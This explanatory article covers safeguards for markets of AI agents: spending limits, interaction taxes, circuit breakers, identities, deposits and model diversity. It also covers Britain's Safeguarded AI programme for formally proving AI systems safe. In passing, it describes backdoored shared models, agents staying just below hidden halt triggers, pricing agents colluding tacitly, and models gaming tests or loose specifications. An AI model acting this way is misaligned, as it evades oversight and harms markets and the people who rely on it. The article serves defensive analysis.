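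A bad update to a widely used AI model could do the same, and so could a sudden suspension like that of Fable 5. An attacker could also choose when to cause the failure, by sending all 1,000 firms an input that makes the shared model fail on the same morning. The attacker would have to find such an input, or would already know one after planting a backdoor in the model.

### Slowing trade down

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rules for whole markets of agents. The researchers worry mainly that specialised agents might together become able to do everything a human can, though none could alone, and that nobody would notice at first. Many of their measures would also help against more ordinary failures.

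A simple measure is to limit how much each agent can spend in a day. This keeps one agent's mistake small, but it delays large purchases that the owner wants. It does less to contain a mistake that many agents make at once. If 1,000 firms use the same model and each sets a daily limit of $10,000, a flaw in that model can still lose them $10 million in a day. The market could also limit the total going to any one seller, but a popular honest seller would sometimes reach that limit too.

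Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to stop them from flooding each other with offers or probing for weaknesses by trial and error. At a tenth of a cent per message, an honest buyer who sends 30 messages pays three cents, while an attacker who sends a million pays $1,000. An attacker who expects to steal more than that will still pay. The tax also makes it more expensive for honest agents to search widely.

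Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity looks abnormal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, warns of a repeat of the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse that many researchers blame on automated trading programs. A circuit breaker could begin by slowing the fastest agents and, if that failed, pause all non-essential trading until someone found the cause. This would interrupt a chain reaction, but it wouldn't recover money already lost, and it would also stop honest trade. Someone could also trigger it deliberately, as with ING's emergency shutdowns.

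Agents might also learn to keep their activity just below the level that triggers a halt. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers secret and vary them. But honest firms would then have trouble predicting what might trigger a halt.

None of these measures removes the advantage of replying first. A marketplace could remove it by holding all offers for ten seconds and then showing them together in random order. Buyers would have to wait, and their agents might still prefer the first offer listed. But the change could also make the market safer. If the first offer usually wins, a seller whose agent spends two seconds on a safety check may lose customers to a seller whose agent skips it. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful sellers charge more, although they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

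### Identities and deposits

A dishonest seller can return under a new name after a ban, or praise himself under many names. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, a digital identity that can't be forged and is linked to a verified legal owner. This would make bans last and help investigators trace harm to its source, but owners would lose their anonymity and small traders would have more paperwork. Like trusted access, it wouldn't stop an attacker who hijacks an honest firm's agent.

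The paper also proposes a deposit that an agent's owner loses if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. If a seller gains $50 from each lie and gets caught one time in ten, the deposit must exceed $500 to make lying unprofitable. Deposits for riskier work would have to be much larger, which could shut out small firms. The overseer is also a model that someone might fool, so the researchers want independent bodies to provide and test it.

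### Several independent models

Identities and spending limits don't prevent firms from failing together. Using different models can. The table shows what happens if the 1,000 firms divide themselves equally among several models, each of which fails independently on 1% of days:

| Models in use | Days with at least one model failure | Firms that fail with each model | Chance on a given day that at least half of all firms fail |
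|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 200 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 100 | about 1 in 40 million |

Using more models makes disruptions more frequent but smaller. It is doubtful that two models are better than one, because disruptions happen twice as often and usually still affect half the firms, although all the firms fail together only once in 10,000 days.

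The figures for five and ten models depend heavily on the models failing independently. If all the models share a flaw that makes them fail on one day in 1,000, all the firms fail at once at least that often, however many models they use. Models may fail together because they share training text or a cloud provider, or because they are vulnerable to the same attack.

Using a variety of models also means testing and maintaining each one, and some firms have to accept a model that isn't the best. If Project Deal is any guide, those firms would get worse prices when they bargained with firms that had better ones.

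A mix of models could also be harder to predict. European Central Bank (ECB) researchers compared agents trained by reinforcement learning with agents based on language models in simulated financial markets. The language-model agents were less coordinated but more unpredictable, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. Variety also doesn't necessarily stop sellers' agents from keeping prices high together. Tomašev and colleagues note that pricing programs can learn to do this by watching the market, without exchanging messages.

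### Separating agents from the wider economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy, perhaps with their own currency, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. Complete separation would make an agent market useless, because its value comes from affecting the outside world. People couldn't keep up with approving every transfer between the two, because agents make thousands of decisions in an instant. No firm or government can impose the separation alone, since others can connect their agents directly to real bank accounts.

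Tomašev and colleagues also want extra checks on any group of agents that gathers too much power or computing capacity, and they list taxes as one possible remedy. Such checks could stop the group from driving out competitors and then resisting correction, but they could also penalise a firm that grew large because its agents were better.

All these rules need someone to keep the register of identities, set the limits and decide when trading stops. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured this system could disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons. A leader planning a coup could use the system to freeze opponents' agents.

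### What financial authorities have said

Financial authorities already look for shared weaknesses, since trouble at one bank can spread to others. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published a report on financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers. According to a press release from FSB (2025), the weaknesses include how critical these suppliers are, how concentrated the market is and how hard they are to replace. The FSB also found this dependence difficult to monitor, partly because data are scarce. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), notes that similar models and training data could also make markets move together.

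In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system as a whole. But it asked for specific work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. The same article reports that three cloud providers supply 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure. Britain has created special powers over suppliers critical to finance, but Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal, 2026). A Treasury minister expected the first decisions on which suppliers to include by the end of the year.

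By October, supervisors were more worried. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators were asking banks how they limit AI agents and how they would shut them down. Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките* reports that eurozone supervisors urged banks to find out where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them safely. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to consider backup systems completely separate from their main technology, which would be expensive to build and maintain.

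On 18 November, the ECB published research showing that institutions using the same AI can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. The paper called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

Being able to switch a model off helps only if something else can do its work. A bank can still fall back on its staff, but this will become harder once the people who knew the job have left. Supervisors in the United States and Britain are urging banks to use the most powerful models to find and fix their own security flaws faster. That is good advice for each bank, but it makes all of them more dependent on the few companies that sell such models.

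## Safeguarded AI: a British programme to prove AI systems safe

Spending limits and circuit breakers reduce the damage that AI agents can do, but only a proof could show that a given harm can't happen. CaMeL offers a small guarantee of this kind, that hidden text in an invoice can't add a step to a payment agent's plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes much broader guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. Its approach extends formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program or machine has an exactly stated property and have a computer check the proof.

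### What a guarantee consists of

Dalrymple and colleagues require three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails. In simplified form, the guarantee is

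P(harm | π, w) ≤ δ, for every w in W

Here π is the AI's way of acting, W is the set of worlds the model allows, "harm" means any breach of the specification, and δ is the highest acceptable risk. If engineers know that a pump fails one day in 1,000, they can include that in the probability. If they can't assign probabilities to something, such as how customers will react to a new price, they include every plausible reaction in W, and the proof has to hold for each.

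The AI that finds the proof needn't be trustworthy. Finding a proof is hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, and people can inspect a program that short. A model with a backdoor could propose a dangerous plan, but it could not produce a valid proof that the plan met a specification ruling out that danger. Testing doesn't provide this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

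The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a controller that acts once a minute, with a one-in-a-million risk of a modelling error each time, this minimum is about 99.9% over a day but only 59% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This improves the yearly figure only if the repeated checks find errors in the model.

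### How the British programme changed

David Dalrymple turned the idea into a programme, Safeguarded AI, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has £59 million, started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA considered testing the gatekeeper on electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. In April 2025, nine teams were due to work on such applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

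ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

By then, ARIA had cancelled an £18 million strand that would have paid a nonprofit to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It then let its existing projects on physical systems finish, dropped a planned second round, and made cybersecurity its main test field. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. By December 2026, the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with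 £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

This is a considerable retreat. A gatekeeper protects the public from a powerful AI only if people can't use that AI without the gatekeeper, and ARIA has concluded that dangerous dual-use AI will not stay out of general circulation. The programme now focuses mainly on strengthening the systems that such AI might attack.

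### An AI that balances an electricity grid

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Dalrymple notes in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) that operators keep spare power stations running at part load in case something fails, and that Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing. He thinks AI could use batteries and renewable energy better and react to faults in milliseconds. But a bad decision by the AI could cause a disastrous blackout. The one that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025 caused at least eight deaths.

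In an invented example, an AI plans the next half hour for a power grid. The world model contains the power stations, lines and batteries, the equations that connect them, and a range for each uncertain quantity. Demand will be between 900 and 1,000 megawatts (MW), wind farms will supply between 150 and 250 MW, and at most one power station, of up to 200 MW, will fail. Engineers then write down the limits. Dalrymple's examples are a minimum voltage and a minimum number of minutes of backup power. In this example, one limit is that supply must be able to cover demand for the whole half hour.

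In the worst case, demand reaches 1,000 MW, the wind farms supply only 150 MW and a 200 MW station fails. If C is the full output of the running stations and B is what the battery can supply, the limit requires

C − 200 + B ≥ 1,000 − 150

so C + B must be at least 1,050 MW. If the AI proposes running 900 MW of power stations alongside a 100 MW battery, the checker refuses the plan. With 950 MW of stations the plan passes, provided the battery holds 50 megawatt-hours, enough for half an hour. The proof covers every combination of demand and wind within the ranges, whereas a test could try only some of them. A real proof would also have to cover voltages, overloaded lines and the first seconds after a failure.

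If a neural network controls the grid, nobody may be able to write such a proof by hand. Ammann suggests using certificates instead, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, V, which gives each state of the grid a number, like height in a bowl. V is zero in the grid's normal state, and for every other state x in the region it covers,

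V(x) > 0 and V(next state) < V(x)

If both conditions hold, disturbances shrink and the grid returns to normal. An AI can search for V while a small, trusted program checks the conditions.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a Safeguarded AI project that trains AI agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Britain expects to connect millions of these devices, too many for one central controller to direct. Grid operators don't yet use such agents because the agents lack safety guarantees. The project's main results in 2026 were a coordination method that accounts for network limits and a demonstration that AI data centres could steady the grid by capping their power use. These are much smaller steps than running a live grid with a controller that has been proven safe.

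### What the grid proof leaves out

An attacker could make the battery report 50 megawatt-hours when it holds only 10. The checker would approve the plan, and in the worst case the battery would run out after six minutes. Engineers could design the world model to allow for an error in any one sensor, but the grid would then need more reserve, and an attacker who controlled several sensors could still cause a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose sensors that reveal tampering.

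The proof doesn't stop a harmful order from someone with authority either. Suppose the head of the grid company tells the AI to cut off a city where protesters are gathering. Cutting off the city lowers demand, which makes the limits on supply and reserves easier to meet, so the plan passes. Engineers can't forbid the AI from ever cutting off a city, because operators sometimes have to do so to prevent a wider blackout. They would have to define when it is justified, and whoever controls the specification could rewrite the definition.

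The world model may also omit an event. If two 200 MW stations have the same fault and fail together, the grid could fall 200 MW short even though the proof was correct. Dalrymple therefore wants operators to keep checking that conditions still match the model. If conditions no longer match, operators can't simply switch the controller off, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. Checking and then switching to the backup works well if the wind is slowly dropping out of its expected range. It may be too slow for a sudden double failure, and false sensor data would also make the checks unreliable.

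### Why aviation's route is slow

Airlines became very safe without anyone proving that planes can't crash. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, according to Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. But deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, halving every seven or eight years. Investigators worked out why planes had crashed, manufacturers and airlines fixed the causes, and everyone could see from the number of crashes whether they were becoming rarer.

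A general technology is harder to improve this way. A flight either lands safely or it doesn't, whereas AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Some failures, such as a backdoor that favours one supplier, may never be discovered. AI companies also replace their models within months, so an old model's record is a weak guide to the next one. Unlike bad weather, attackers look for weaknesses and change their methods after each repair. Even aviation's accident rate would be too high in a large AI economy. With a billion tasks a day, one serious failure in 16 million would mean more than 60 daily.

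Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade. The comparison suits a power grid, which obeys known physics, but nobody has an equally good theory of how people behave.

### Whether anyone can model people, biology and economies

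The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This works for an electricity grid, where a household can use any amount of power up to the limit of its connection. It is less suited to an AI that gives advice, because a person might do almost anything with an answer. If the model allows for all of those uses, the AI may be provably safe only if it refuses to answer.

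Biology has a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. In an economy, people may also respond to the model itself, as traders do when they learn what triggers a trading halt.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. That is true, but somebody still has to estimate ε, and events nobody thought of are the hardest to include in that estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This doesn't follow for misuse, because an attacker needs only one plan that works. A poisoner, for example, doesn't need a complete model of the body, but the defender's model has to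 cover every plan that might work.

Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. But a precise proof based on a poor model could still give people too much confidence.

The objection is much weaker for narrow controllers and ordinary software. The US military research agency DARPA funded formally verified flight-control software between 2012 and 2017, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert red teams couldn't break it. The need for such software has grown since. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. During Project Glasswing, volunteers couldn't repair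 flaws as fast as AI found them. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in advance, which leaves fewer to repair.

### AI that writes proofs about software

Proofs have taken too much work for most software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann's 2026 letter in SoTA Letters, gives the example of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and according to Ammann's revised plan, the work has grown faster than the size of the system.

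AI is starting to reduce this cost. Ammann's letter in SoTA Letters cites a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, in which general-purpose models had to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in their best proof language, but on only 44% and 27% in the two others. Even the lower success rates are useful, because the checker rejects failed proofs, so a failure wastes time but doesn't let a faulty program through.

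In early 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. Zlib is a compression library found on almost every computer. The team also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The value of such a proof depends heavily on the specification. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this property, which doesn't cover malicious files that no compressor produced.

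Proofs are also harder for an AI to cheat on than tests. A model can write code that passes a set of tests without doing what the programmer wanted, while a proof has to cover every case. But the model can still exploit a specification that leaves something out. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people's main job will be to check that the specifications capture what they want. ARIA also pays an independent red team to attack the projects' software every eight weeks.

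Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. In a keynote abstract on the seL4 website (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that a system built from verified components may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven.

### Which work could carry a guarantee

The most suitable tasks are those where engineers can define harm as a physical quantity or a state of a program:

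| Task | What engineers might prove | What would remain unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Running a grid or water plant | Supply stays within limits despite listed failures | That the sensors are accurate and the orders legitimate |
| Writing basic software | The program meets its specification for every input | That its users have good intentions |
| Paying invoices | Money goes only to listed accounts, up to the amount ordered | That the goods were worth buying |
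| Managing medicine stocks | Stocks stay above a minimum if demand and deliveries stay in range | What happens in an unforeseen shortage |
| Making DNA to order | The machine never makes a sequence on a banned list | That an unlisted sequence is harmless |

ARIA has also funded work in several of these fields outside cybersecurity. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. If such models and proof tools become reusable, each new AI system will take less work to verify, whereas red-teaming has to start again with every new AI model.

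Proofs would be less useful for forecasts of epidemics, the climate or the economy. For these, Ammann's plan aims for consistency instead of correctness, so a proof might show that the parts of a forecast agree with each other, but not that the forecast is right.

Safety is harder to prove in law, teaching, sales, management and most other office work, because the effects of this work depend on what other people do. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even defining harmful advice is hard. A firm could use a simpler measure, such as the number of complaints, but an AI that aimed for few complaints might learn to flatter customers instead of helping them. Engineers could still prove some properties of the software around such an AI, for example that it can't send a client's files outside the firm.

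These guarantees also cover only systems that somebody has verified. They don't restrict an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, although verified systems may have fewer flaws for him to exploit.
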